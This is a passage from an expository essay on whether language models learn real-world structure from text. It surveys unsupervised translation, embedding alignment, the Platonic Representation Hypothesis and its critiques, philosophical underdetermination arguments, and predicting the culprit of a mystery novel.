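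Sutskever returned to the idea in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which the post *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* transcribes. He said that with enough dimensions in the data, "you might be able to almost fully recover F" from the condition on distributions. He then connected this to compression. If C(X) is the length of file X after compression, a good compressor satisfies

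C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y),

apart from a small constant. The difference between the two sides measures the structure that the compressor has found in both files. If a simple function turns one language into the other, he argued, a good enough compressor will make use of it. Log loss is also a compressed length, so a text predictor that learns from both languages can lower its loss by discovering how they correspond. Whether training finds the correspondence is a separate matter, and the clearest early evidence that a program could find it came from word embeddings.

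### Rotating one language onto another

In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and colleagues matched languages by rotating one language's word embeddings to line up with another's. They started with embeddings computed separately from each language's Wikipedia, which made each word a point in a 300-dimensional space. Because the orientation of each space is arbitrary, "cat" may be far from "gato", even though "cat" is near "dog" and "gato" is near "perro".

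The matching then has three stages.

1. *A rough rotation.* A program multiplies every English embedding by a matrix W. A second network, the discriminator, receives points from both languages and learns to tell rotated English words from Spanish ones. The program adjusts W to make the discriminator fail, which pushes the two clouds of points into the same shape and position.
2. *Refinement.* Among the most frequent words, the program picks out pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours and treats them as a provisional dictionary. It then calculates the rotation that brings these pairs as close together as possible. If the columns of X and Y hold the embeddings of the paired words, this is the W that minimises the total distance ‖WX − Y‖, and a standard formula gives it directly.
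3. *Translation.* To translate an English word, the program rotates its embedding and looks for the closest Spanish word.

Some words, called hubs, lie close to a great many others and would turn up as the translation of all of them. Conneau and colleagues therefore corrected the measure of closeness:

corrected similarity = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y).

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the rotated English word and the Spanish word, and each r is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose "cat" has a similarity of 0.60 to "gato" and 0.62 to a hub, and r is 0.45 for "gato" and 0.60 for the hub. Leaving out the r for "cat", which is subtracted from both scores, "gato" scores 1.20 − 0.45 = 0.75 and the hub scores 1.24 − 0.60 = 0.64, so the correct word now ranks first. For English to Spanish, the rough rotation alone translated 69.8% of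 test words correctly. The correction raised this to 75.7%, and adding refinement raised it to 81.7%.

The table compares the full method with one that learned its rotation from a dictionary of 5,000 words. The program had to choose each translation from 200,000 words, so random guessing would almost never succeed.

| Translation | Without a dictionary | With a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
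| English to French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| English to German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| English to Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| English to Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| English to Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |

The dictionary did not improve accuracy for Spanish, French or German. Accuracy was much lower for Russian and Chinese, but it was also low with the dictionary, so part of the difficulty is that no rotation fits these languages well. The Esperanto scores are low partly because the test dictionary ignored words with several meanings.

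These results are hard to dismiss as an artefact of a flexible method, because W is very restricted. Conneau and colleagues kept it close to a pure rotation (or a reflection), which leaves the distances between English words unchanged. A rotation in 300 dimensions has 44,850 adjustable numbers, fewer than one for every four words in the vocabulary, so it can't store a dictionary. The same rotation applies to every English word, so it has to move "cat", "Tuesday" and "democracy" to the right places all at once.

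### From words to sentences

Word-by-word translation produces poor sentences. Conneau and colleagues' program turned the Esperanto for "I sometimes talk to my neighbor across the fence" into "sorry sometimes speaks with my neighbor across the barrier". In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017), Lample, Conneau and colleagues used translations of this quality as the starting point for a better translator, again without any paired sentences.

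A single network learned two tasks. In the first, it received a sentence with some words missing and others slightly out of order, and had to restore the original. This taught it what normal sentences look like in each language. In the second, called back-translation, the current version of the system translated a real French sentence into bad English, and the network had to recover the original French. Because the target was always real French, the network learned to turn bad English into good French. The same task in the other direction improved its English, so the next round had better translations to learn from. A discriminator also pushed the network to represent English and French sentences in the same way internally.

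Lample and colleagues tested the system with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its words and phrases match a human translation. Between English and French, the system scored 32.8 on short image captions and 15.1 on a standard translation benchmark. On the benchmark, it did as well as a similar system trained on 100,000 pairs of translated sentences, though developers often train on millions. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017) described another system that learned from the same two tasks.

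Back-translation can't detect a mistake that is reversed on the way back. If a system translates "Monday" as "mardi", which means Tuesday, and "mardi" as "Monday", the original sentence comes back unchanged. Only the distributions of words in the two languages can reveal the mistake, for example because French people complain about going back to work on "lundi". If the words for Monday and Tuesday were used in exactly the same way in both languages, the text would contain no evidence of the mistake.

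### Where the matching fails

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) argue in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* that Conneau and colleagues had chosen favourable conditions. When Søgaard and colleagues ran the method themselves, they reproduced the success with Spanish. But the method correctly translated only about 45% of the test words from English into Hungarian and Polish, 33% into Turkish, and fewer than one in a thousand into Estonian, Finnish and Greek.

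More Finnish text didn't help, even when Søgaard and colleagues used 1.7 billion words of it. They suspected that grammar was the cause. Finnish and Estonian use word endings for much of what English expresses with separate words, so one English noun corresponds to many forms. Accuracy between Finnish and Estonian, which are closely related, was about 30%.

Subject matter was at least as important. Søgaard and colleagues tested the method on English and Spanish text from Wikipedia, the European Parliament and medical documents. It worked whenever both texts came from the same source and scored close to zero when they came from different ones. Cutting the Wikipedia text to 1.1 million sentences per language also lowered accuracy, from 81% to 47%. Even with the usual amount of text, the method failed when the English and Spanish embeddings came from different algorithms.

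Complete translation systems have similar weaknesses. Without paired sentences, they score close to zero on some languages for which there is little text.

A failure to match two languages can mean that they have too little structure in common, or that the program didn't find the structure they share. Several of these failures were of the second kind. About one run in ten with Estonian, Finnish or Greek reached the accuracy of Turkish, although only the random starting point had changed. Compressing the embeddings from 300 dimensions to 40 raised accuracy for the three languages to between 14% and 24%. Accuracy rose further, to 31% for Estonian, 28% for Finnish and 43% for Greek, when Søgaard and colleagues gave the program a very weak hint, a starting dictionary of the words spelled the same in both languages. With the same hint, many of the failed attempts to match texts on different subjects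 also succeeded.

Shared spelling is such an effective hint that it can make a method look more independent of outside help than it is. The system in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2018) joins the text of both languages before splitting words into pieces. A word that English and French spell the same way, such as "information", therefore gets the same tokens in both, which in effect gives the system a small dictionary. Conneau and colleagues' matching method doesn't use spelling across languages. Søgaard and colleagues found that this method did worse on English words with the same spelling and meaning in Spanish (46%) than on words with different spellings (62%).

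The approach assumes that the embeddings of two languages have roughly the same shape, which is only partly true. Søgaard and colleagues took the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations, and for each language drew a network linking each word to its nearest neighbour. The two networks had different shapes. A looser measure of similarity between such networks had a correlation of 0.89 with how well the method matched a pair of languages.

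### Whether structure can determine what words refer to

Philosophers have argued for a century about how much structure alone can establish. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how things are related but not what the things or the relations are. Suppose we know only that there are three things, and that some relation holds between the first and the second and between the second and the third. Any three objects fit this description, even a teapot, the Moon and the number seven, because we can define a relation that holds between the teapot and the Moon, between the Moon and seven, and in no other case. Newman concluded that if we know only the world's structure, we know only how many things it contains.

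Hilary Putnam later used a similar argument against the idea that the truth of our sentences determines what our words refer to. Suppose "Rex" refers to a dog and "Tom" to a cat. We can reinterpret "Rex" to refer to the cat and "Tom" to the dog, then reinterpret every other word to compensate. "Barks", for example, now applies to an animal if the animal it was swapped with barks. "Rex barks" is still true, and so is every other sentence that was true before. A learner who had read every true sentence in English could not tell from them which interpretation was intended.

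One reply, associated with the philosopher David Lewis, is that only some lists of pairs are natural relations, meaning that they mark real features of the world. Eating is one, unlike the relation invented for the teapot and the Moon. If words can refer only to natural properties and relations, most of Newman's and Putnam's alternatives disappear. But the learner's text doesn't contain this restriction, so defenders of the reply have to explain where it comes from.

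Matching two languages avoids much of the problem, because the program isn't free to invent a relation. It measures the same thing on both sides, such as how often words occur together, and looks for a pairing of words that preserves it. The answer can still be ambiguous if the structure is symmetrical. Take three English words and suppose the only information is which of them occur in the same sentence:

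shark – salmon – herring.

In Welsh, "siarc" occurs with "eog" and "eog" with "bennog". There are six ways to pair three words with three others. "Salmon" must go with "eog", since each occurs with both of the other words in its language. But "shark" can go with "siarc" and "herring" with "bennog", or the other way round. Both pairings preserve every link, and more text of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them. If the text also indicates who eats whom, the links have a direction:

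shark → salmon → herring.

If the Welsh chain is "siarc → eog → bennog", only one of the six possible pairings with the English words preserves which animal eats which. Pairing "shark" with "bennog", for example, would imply that the herring eats the salmon.

Numbers can remove the symmetry, just as arrows can. If "shark" occurs with "salmon" five times as often as "herring" does in both languages, even the undirected chain has only one good match. Word embeddings contain similar numerical information in the distances between many thousands of words, which is why a rotation can match the two languages without any arrows. A perfectly regular part of the structure would still be ambiguous. Twelve months spaced evenly around a circle can be matched to the months of another language in 24 ways, by starting at any month and going in either direction. December can be identified by its connection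 with other words, such as "Christmas".

### When translation without paired text is possible

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) turned this reasoning into a theory in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. They belong to or work with Project CETI, which aims to translate sperm whale communication. The fish and their Welsh names come from this paper, which represents each language as a network of facts about which animal eats which. One of these facts is that sharks eat sharks, which helps to identify "siarc" because it is the only Welsh noun that occurs twice in one sentence.

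In their first model the networks are random. The English one has n concepts, each with d links on average, and the other language has r of the same concepts. The two networks agree to a degree α, where 1 means that they agree on every link among the shared concepts and 0 means that their links are independent. The learner sees m sentences in the other language and chooses the translation that makes them most plausible in English. With 99% probability, its share of errors is at most a constant times

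log n / (α² d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

More text reduces the second term but not the first, because different groups of concepts may have the same pattern of links, like the two ends of the chain. The first term shrinks as each concept acquires more links. If the agreement α falls by half, the first term becomes four times as large, and concepts need four times as many links to make up for it. A rich language is therefore easier to match than a simple one, and needs less in common with English. Goldwasser and colleagues confirmed this pattern on small random networks of about ten concepts.

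The other model drops the assumption that languages consist of facts about pairs of concepts. It assumes only that some texts are nonsense in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", and that the learner should reject translators that produce nonsense. The error then depends on how simple the translator is compared with the language. If there are |Θ| possible translators, |T| texts in the other language and a share α of common nonsense, the error is at most a constant times

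log |Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|)).

The logarithm measures how long a description of the translator has to be. A rotation has a much shorter description than a list of arbitrary word pairs.

In this second model, the two languages don't have to be about the same subjects. Whales don't discuss smartphones, but a correct translation of a whale's message should still be plausible English. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a translator that renders "reef" as "ocean basin". Doing so in only one paragraph makes the text incoherent. If the translator does it everywhere, the text has sea turtles living in the ocean basin, and GPT-3 gave that version roughly a thousandth of the probability of the correct one. The translator can change "turtle" too, but each change creates new oddities elsewhere.

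Both models show only that the text contains enough information, since the learner may need an impractical amount of computation to use it. Søgaard and colleagues' Finnish experiments suggest that this difficulty matters in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues also measure success against a correct translator, which they assume exists. They acknowledge that two beings could converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. This is Putnam's problem again, and the theory makes it improbable for rich languages but doesn't rule it out.

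Matching two languages doesn't connect either of them to things in the world. If Bender and Koller's octopus tapped a second cable that carried Spanish, it could work out that "coconut" corresponds to "coco", but it still couldn't pick out a coconut. If someone then showed it what "coco" refers to, it would also understand "coconut".

### Matching the embeddings of whole passages

Modern language models can also turn a whole passage into a single embedding. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate between the embeddings of different models with a method called vec2vec. This is harder than matching words in one respect, because two collections of passages may have no passage in common, while two vocabularies contain mostly the same concepts. Jha and colleagues gave each model a million passages from the same set of questions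 and Wikipedia answers, and gave no passage to both.

In vec2vec, one small network converts each model's embeddings into a common space, and another converts them from that space into either model's format. Training combines four penalties.

| Part of the loss | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | Discriminators can tell translated embeddings from real ones, or can tell in the common space which model an embedding came from |
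| Reconstruction loss | An embedding changes when it goes into the common space and back to its own format |
| Cycle-consistency loss | An embedding changes when it goes to the other model's format and back |
| Vector space preservation loss | Translation changes how similar the embeddings are to one another |

Cycle consistency, like back-translation, cannot detect a consistent swap, because translating back reverses it. Preserving similarities rules out many swaps, because two passages can be swapped only if they are related to all the others in the same way. For one pair of models, the full method picked out the right embedding 91% of the time. Removing either penalty, or the discriminators in the common space, reduced this to 0%.

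The test was to translate one model's embedding of a passage and use it to find the other model's embedding of the same passage among 8,192 candidates. Accuracy was between 82% and 100% for all pairs of the five main models. Three of the five were built on the same earlier model, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly even without translation. The convincing results come from pairs with different origins, where accuracy was also between 82% and 100%, although comparing the embeddings directly was no better than guessing.

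Jha and colleagues then applied the same translators to text unlike anything in training. On tweets, accuracy stayed above 80% for nearly all model pairs. On hospital records, it fell to between 1% and 60% for pairs with different origins. GTR and E5 had the lowest accuracy, 1% in both directions. Even for that pair, the right record ranked about 1,000th to 1,400th on average, compared with about 4,100th by chance. Hospital records resemble one another closely, so a translation could preserve the general meaning and still miss the exact record. But the drop shows that a mapping learned on encyclopedic text isn't equally accurate on every subject.

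Jha and colleagues think their results support a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that capable models converge on the same representation whatever their design. But vec2vec was fragile, so they had to train it from several starting points and keep the best result.

A simpler method, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), works at least as well on the original test. It replaces the networks with a linear map that is close to a rotation. The program sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, calculates how similar the clusters are to one another, and looks for the pairing between the two models' clusters that best preserves these similarities. This is the puzzle of the sharks and the salmon, with numbers in place of links. The program repeats this step 30 times to reduce errors, then describes each passage by its similarity to all the paired clusters. It provisionally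 matches passages with similar descriptions, calculates a rotation from these matches, and refines the rotation much as Conneau and colleagues did.

Accuracy was between 96% and 100% for every pair of models. The program needed about 50,000 passages and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor for vec2vec. These results show that the models' representations of question-and-answer text differ by little more than a rotation. Dar tested the program only on that kind of text, so the results don't show whether a linear map does better on hospital records.

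### The world, human minds or similar texts

The models in these experiments all learned from human writing, much of it probably the same web pages. They could easily have represented the same passages in similar ways even if that writing had been systematically wrong about the world. vec2vec is therefore good evidence that different networks extract the same structure from text, but it doesn't show where that structure comes from.

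Word translation is better evidence, because English and Spanish texts have few words in common. But Søgaard and colleagues call Wikipedia a "near-parallel corpus", since its editions cover many of the same subjects. In Conneau and colleagues' own tests, replacing general web text with Wikipedia raised English-to-Italian accuracy from 45% to 66%, and they attributed most of the gain to the change of text. When they matched English with English, the match was perfect if both sets of embeddings came from the same text. If one set came from Wikipedia and the other from news reports, the method worked less well, especially with rare words, even though the writers shared a language, a kind of mind and a world, and the texts differed only in style and choice of subjects.

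This shows that similar texts matter for these methods, but not that the structure comes from the texts alone. Nobody could match a street map of Paris to one of Rome, yet the map of Paris still gets its shape from Paris. Texts on the same subject may be similar because they describe the same part of the world. To rule out copying, researchers could remove translated articles and articles on the same topics, and see whether a better method can still match what remains. The partial success with identical spellings suggests that a better method could.

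It is harder to tell how much of the structure common to many languages reflects the world and how much reflects human minds, because everyone who speaks those languages has human senses. Colour offers one test. Violet light has the shortest visible wavelength and red light the longest, but people see purple as close to red. If the common structure also places purple next to red, that placement reflects human vision rather than the order of wavelengths. Researchers could look for other subjects where perception and measurement disagree.

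A cleaner experiment would use artificial agents that develop their own signals while cooperating on a task. Researchers could give two groups different senses in the same simulated world, or the same senses in different worlds, and have both groups communicate about the same range of tasks. If the structure comes mainly from the world, changing the world should weaken the match more than changing the senses does. If it comes mainly from the agents' minds, the reverse should happen. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) studies the translation of languages that agents develop this way.

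Translating sperm whale communication would be a natural version of the experiment. Sperm whales share an ocean with us but have different senses and none of our books, so a successful translation would be strong evidence that much of the structure comes from the world. If a translated message says that orcas are approaching, somebody can check whether they arrive. Fluent English alone would not establish success, since a faulty translator could also produce it.

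## Whether text models and image models arrive at the same structure

Two text models may represent the same things as similar only because they learned from similar texts. Shared text can't explain the same agreement between a language model and a network trained only on photographs. If those two agree, the cause has to be something that affects both pictures and text, either the things themselves or the people who photograph and describe them.

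The most useful image models for this comparison are those, such as DINOv2, that learned from pictures without labels or captions. CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, so its agreement with text models is much less surprising.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", whatever kind of data they learn from. It too describes images and text as projections of one underlying world. The title refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. The paper suggests three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks at once than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

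They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world, in which every event produces its own distinct picture and its own distinct description. A certain type of network learns to place observations a and b so that their similarity equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which measures how much more often a and b occur close together than they would by chance. If saddles turn up near horses eight times as often as chance predicts, the value is log₂ 8 = 3. Because pictures and descriptions both correspond one to one with events, these values are the same for both, and so the two networks arrive at the same arrangement.

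Huh and colleagues accept that their proof depends on the one-to-one correspondence, which the underdetermination critics deny. Language may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no photograph shows "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest that agreement between the models may rise only to a limit set by the information that pictures and text share.

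The test of agreement used 1,024 photographs from Wikipedia with their captions. Each photograph was matched with the ten others that an image model represented most similarly to it, and each caption with the ten others that a language model represented most similarly to it. An item's score is the share of its ten photographs whose captions are among its ten captions, so two matches give a score of 0.2. The score for the two models is the average over all items.

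Language models that predicted text better scored higher on similarity to the image models. This is consistent with Sutskever's remark to Huang that a network's picture of the world gains resolution as its predictions improve. But the score reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance, which means the models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the shortfall from a perfect score is noise or a real difference.

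They also arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in small photographs. The result resembled both human colour perception and the arrangement that Abdou and colleagues had found in text-only models. However, cameras record red, green and blue light to suit human eyes, so photographs are not fully independent of human perception.

### Agreement that arises by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the reported trend came from the size of the networks. Larger language models usually have more layers and represent each item with more numbers, and both raise the similarity score even when two models have nothing in common.

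The number of values per item, called the width, mainly affects global measures. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the items at once. Suppose two unrelated models describe n items with d₁ and d₂ random values of variance 1. The squared covariances between the two sets of values don't add up to zero, but on average to

d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

After normalisation, the chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of items and d is the number of values representing each one. It is substantial with only 1,024 items and thousands of values for each. The chance level for counting shared neighbours is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours. For ten neighbours this is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of how many values represent each item.

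Deeper networks can get higher similarity scores by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model give 768 comparisons, and the best of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 50.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer belonged to the photographs, and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles show what scores arise by chance. The threshold is the score that only about 5% of them exceed, and

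corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. With an observed score of 0.16 and a threshold of 0.02, the corrected score would be 0.14/0.98, or about 0.14.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 under CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 under Procrustes distance, both of which are global measures. It stayed near 0.85 when agreement was measured by shared neighbours. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are near each other but not on the overall arrangement, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

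### Neighbours and distances

Unlike neighbour counts, global measures like CKA cover the whole collection and depend on numerical distances or similarities, not only on which items are closest. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that either difference could explain why only the neighbour count survived the correction.

To separate them, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree. This is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length, like the shortest road network joining a set of towns. For 1,024 items the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. All 204 pairs of models scored significantly above chance after the shuffling correction, and more capable models generally scored higher.

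They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. A shared link counts fully if both models give it the same length, after adjusting for overall scale, and otherwise receives the weight

w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ),

where D₁ and D₂ are the two lengths and a smaller τ makes the rule stricter. They applied the same rule to shared neighbours.

| Strictness | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
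|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any stricter rule would lower the scores, so the drop alone is weak evidence. But the advantage of more capable models also shrank as the rule became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. You et al. conclude that text and image models converge on which items belong together across the whole collection, but much less on how far apart the items are.

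The tree is a less independent test of global structure than it may seem, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its single nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This probably helps explain why the two scores were so closely correlated across the 204 pairs (rank correlation 0.968). The finding about distances doesn't depend on the tree.

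Two scenes are often more alike in their captions than in photographs, or the reverse. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, compare two pictures of a small bird on a branch. On a scale where 1 means identical, the captions had a similarity of 0.97 and the photographs −0.06. Two city scenes, one with red double-decker buses and one with a spire at night, scored 0.96 as photographs but 0.44 as captions. Text models also usually capture that Paris is to France as London is to the UK, but image models do much worse on such analogies, partly because a country is hard to photograph. Since these differences come from the data, Gideoni and colleagues expect them to persist however large the models become.

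### How fine the agreement is

In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and some may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the score for agreement between text and image models on ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so a larger collection doesn't by itself destroy agreement. With more candidates, an image model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues again counted the nearest 1% as neighbours, agreement between text and images was stable.

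So the models agree on broad categories and much less on the order within them. Koepke and colleagues tested whether this gap arises because captions leave out too much. They tried captions of up to 500 words, but the improvement stalled at between 100 and 250 words. Even with longer captions, on a measure that compares the order of all the distances, text and image models reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement found between image models. The researchers conclude that both kinds of model represent fine detail but organise it differently. This is a bigger problem for the Platonic hypothesis than for Sutskever's argument, which requires text to contain information about the world but doesn't require language models to organise it as image models do.

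They also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend when ability is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly continues when ability is measured by predicting text. The captions seem to matter here. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on several sets of pictures. The correlation between a model's general knowledge and its agreement with an image model was 0.46 with noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 when they shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so accurate and informative captions matter more than long ones. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement.

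With the better captions, text and image models shared over 30% of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. These sets again had only 1,024 items, so the result supports growing agreement on broad structure but does not resolve the problem with fine detail.

### Matching pictures to words without pairs

All these comparisons use captions to match pictures with text. A harder test gives a program only the distances among some pictures and the distances among some words, and has it work out which picture goes with which word. Conneau and colleagues solved this task for two languages. Jha and colleagues' vec2vec also worked without matched pairs, but only between text models.

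Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, began with ten categories, including cats, dogs, ships and aeroplanes. They averaged an image model's embeddings of the pictures in each category and a language model's embeddings of phrases naming it. If Xᵢⱼ is the distance between picture categories i and j, and Y holds the distances between the words, the program looks for the pairing π that minimises

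Σ (Xᵢⱼ − Y_π(i)π(j))².

There are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten categories with ten words, few enough to find the best one with certainty. Random pairing would get 10% right. The best image model, DINOv2, got 80% right on one set of pictures. It got 100% right with a different language model and a set of sharper pictures of the same categories. Most other image models also beat chance. But the results were unstable. In another comparison, DINOv2 averaged 69.5% on the first set, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points between runs.

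For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues used the correct pairs to select categories on which the two models already agreed, drawing from two sets of 100. Accuracy was often high with fewer than 40 categories and fell as they added more. The result shows that sizeable sets of categories can be matched, but a program without any pairs could not choose categories this way.

The program also had help in the ten-category test, because the pictures had already been sorted into categories. In a final experiment, a program grouped unlabelled pictures by similarity and then matched the groups to words. The best combination of models labelled 51.1% of pictures correctly and the worst 26.8%, compared with 10% by chance.

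If Bender and Koller's octopus had a pile of unlabelled photographs, it might be able to use this method to work out which show dogs and which show ships. The method provides direct evidence that relations among words can help determine what they refer to, at least for a few very different categories. The octopus probably couldn't tell a coconut from a mango this way. Some sets of categories may also be too symmetrical to have a unique match, and the calculation becomes impractical at around 100 categories.

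Matching broad categories may not require a sophisticated model of objects. Schnaus and colleagues found some agreement with captions even when they compared photographs by their raw pixels. They suggest that pictures of related things often have similar colours. For example, many animals are photographed against green landscapes.

### Whether human attention is the common cause

People chose the subject of each of these photographs, how to frame it and what to mention in the caption. A photographer points the camera at the dog, and the caption writer mentions the dog and ignores the skirting board. Text and image models might therefore agree because both learn what people notice. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, that models converge towards the statistical structure that generates their observations. If people select the observations,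 their habits of selection are part of that structure.

Collecting several captions for each scene helps only with the habits that differ between writers. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats these differences as measurement noise. In this model,

measured agreement = underlying agreement × reliability of the picture × reliability of the caption,

where reliability is 1 if different pictures or captions of the same scene always produce the same representation. Kutlu estimated it for captions by comparing several descriptions of each scene. For eleven of the sixteen language models, agreement with DINOv2 on photographs was between 0.27 and 0.52 with one caption, and between 0.64 and 0.67 after the correction. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from what individual writers happened to mention. But if every writer ignores the skirting board,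 the method counts this as a property of the scene. Kutlu accordingly says that the corrected figure measures agreement with the expected human caption and not with the scene itself.

Human attention probably doesn't explain all of the agreement between text and image models. It can explain why there are so many pictures of dogs, but photographs of dogs resemble photographs of cats mainly because both animals have fur, four legs and similar faces. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so it couldn't have learned from them that people group the two animals together. Still, people also photograph both animals on sofas and mention the sofas in writing, so we can't tell from existing data how much of the agreement comes from the animals and how much from these habits.

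Pictures that nobody framed could help test whether human attention explains the similarity between text models and image models. Satellites photograph deserts and ports on a fixed schedule, and researchers could compare these images with descriptions of the same places by writers who had never seen the images. Measurements that human senses can't make would be even more independent. For example, geologists choose which minerals to analyse, but a mineral's structure determines its X-ray pattern. If text models represented minerals as similar when their X-ray patterns were similar, human attention would be a poor explanation, provided that the training text didn't report the patterns.

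Researchers could also ask different groups to describe the same scenes, with one group concentrating on the people, another on the materials and a third on the background. Collecting several captions from each group would let them apply Kutlu's correction. If agreement with an image model depended heavily on the instructions, the usual scores would also depend heavily on what captioners normally notice.

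A simulated world would give researchers the most control. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that models which learn to predict the same environment develop similar representations, though their architecture limits the similarity. To extend the comparison to text, one program could take pictures of a simulated world from random positions while another described random facts about it. Researchers would then train an image model on the pictures and a language model on the descriptions. People would still design the simulation and choose its vocabulary, but any agreement between the models couldn't come from what photographers and writers find interesting.

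## Guessing the culprit of a mystery novel

Sutskever's example of a prediction that requires understanding comes from a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and unclear clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everybody, promises to "reveal the identity of whoever committed the crime" and says "that person's name is". "Predict that word", meaning the name, Sutskever told Huang in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. Huang replied that naming the murderer takes a fair amount of reasoning, because a reader has to consider all the characters' strengths, weaknesses and intentions.

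He meant the example to support his claim that GPT-4 understood text better because it predicted text better. One correct guess would be weak evidence of understanding, since a random guess among five suspects is right 20% of the time. A model that names the culprit in most of a large set of novels must have learned something, but that could be how to solve crimes or how authors write mysteries.

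### Clues and conventions

Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, separate these two abilities by defining several idealised readers. The "brilliant reader" uses only the clues and draws the best possible conclusions from them, as Hercule Poirot would. The "know-it-all reader" also knows how such stories are written, including the author's favourite twists, the kinds of character who tend to be guilty, and the probability of every possible continuation. This reader can also infer from the number of pages left that the revelation is near, which no detective inside the story could do. A "gullible reader" takes the most prominent clues at face value, like Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson.

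The know-it-all reader is the ideal predictor applied to guessing the culprit. Knowing an author's habits can improve a predictor's log loss just as much as knowing about poisons or alibis.

Wagner and colleagues measure a reader's ignorance with a quantity that equals, on average, the log loss on the culprit's name. They compare a brilliant reader, who interprets the clues perfectly, with a know-it-all reader, who also knows the genre's conventions. A type of story has "clue sufficiency" if, at every step, this loss falls by about as much for the brilliant reader as for the know-it-all. Knowing the conventions then adds almost nothing for the brilliant reader, but it can still help someone who interprets the clues badly. A correct guess therefore doesn't prove that a model solved the crime, even when the clues are sufficient.

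Sometimes no text determines the culprit. Charles Dickens died in 1870 before finishing *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, and many later writers supplied endings. Wagner and colleagues point out that the know-it-all reader could say how likely each ending is but not which one Dickens would have chosen. A predictor that gave the leading suspect a probability of 0.7 might be making the best possible estimate, but we can't score it because Dickens never wrote the ending.

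When a mystery writer has planted good clues, a reader can work out the writer's choice of culprit from them, because changing the culprit on the last page would make the story incoherent. The critic Marty Roth, whom Wagner and colleagues cite, therefore seems to go too far in arguing that solving any mystery is an illusion because the writer has decided the outcome in advance.

### How a fair mystery can surprise

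Readers expect a mystery to be fair, meaning that the clues support the solution, but they also want the solution to surprise them. Wagner and colleagues prove that no single way of reading can deliver both in full. Their theorem compares any reader with the brilliant one:

surprise + coherence ≤ gap between the two readers.

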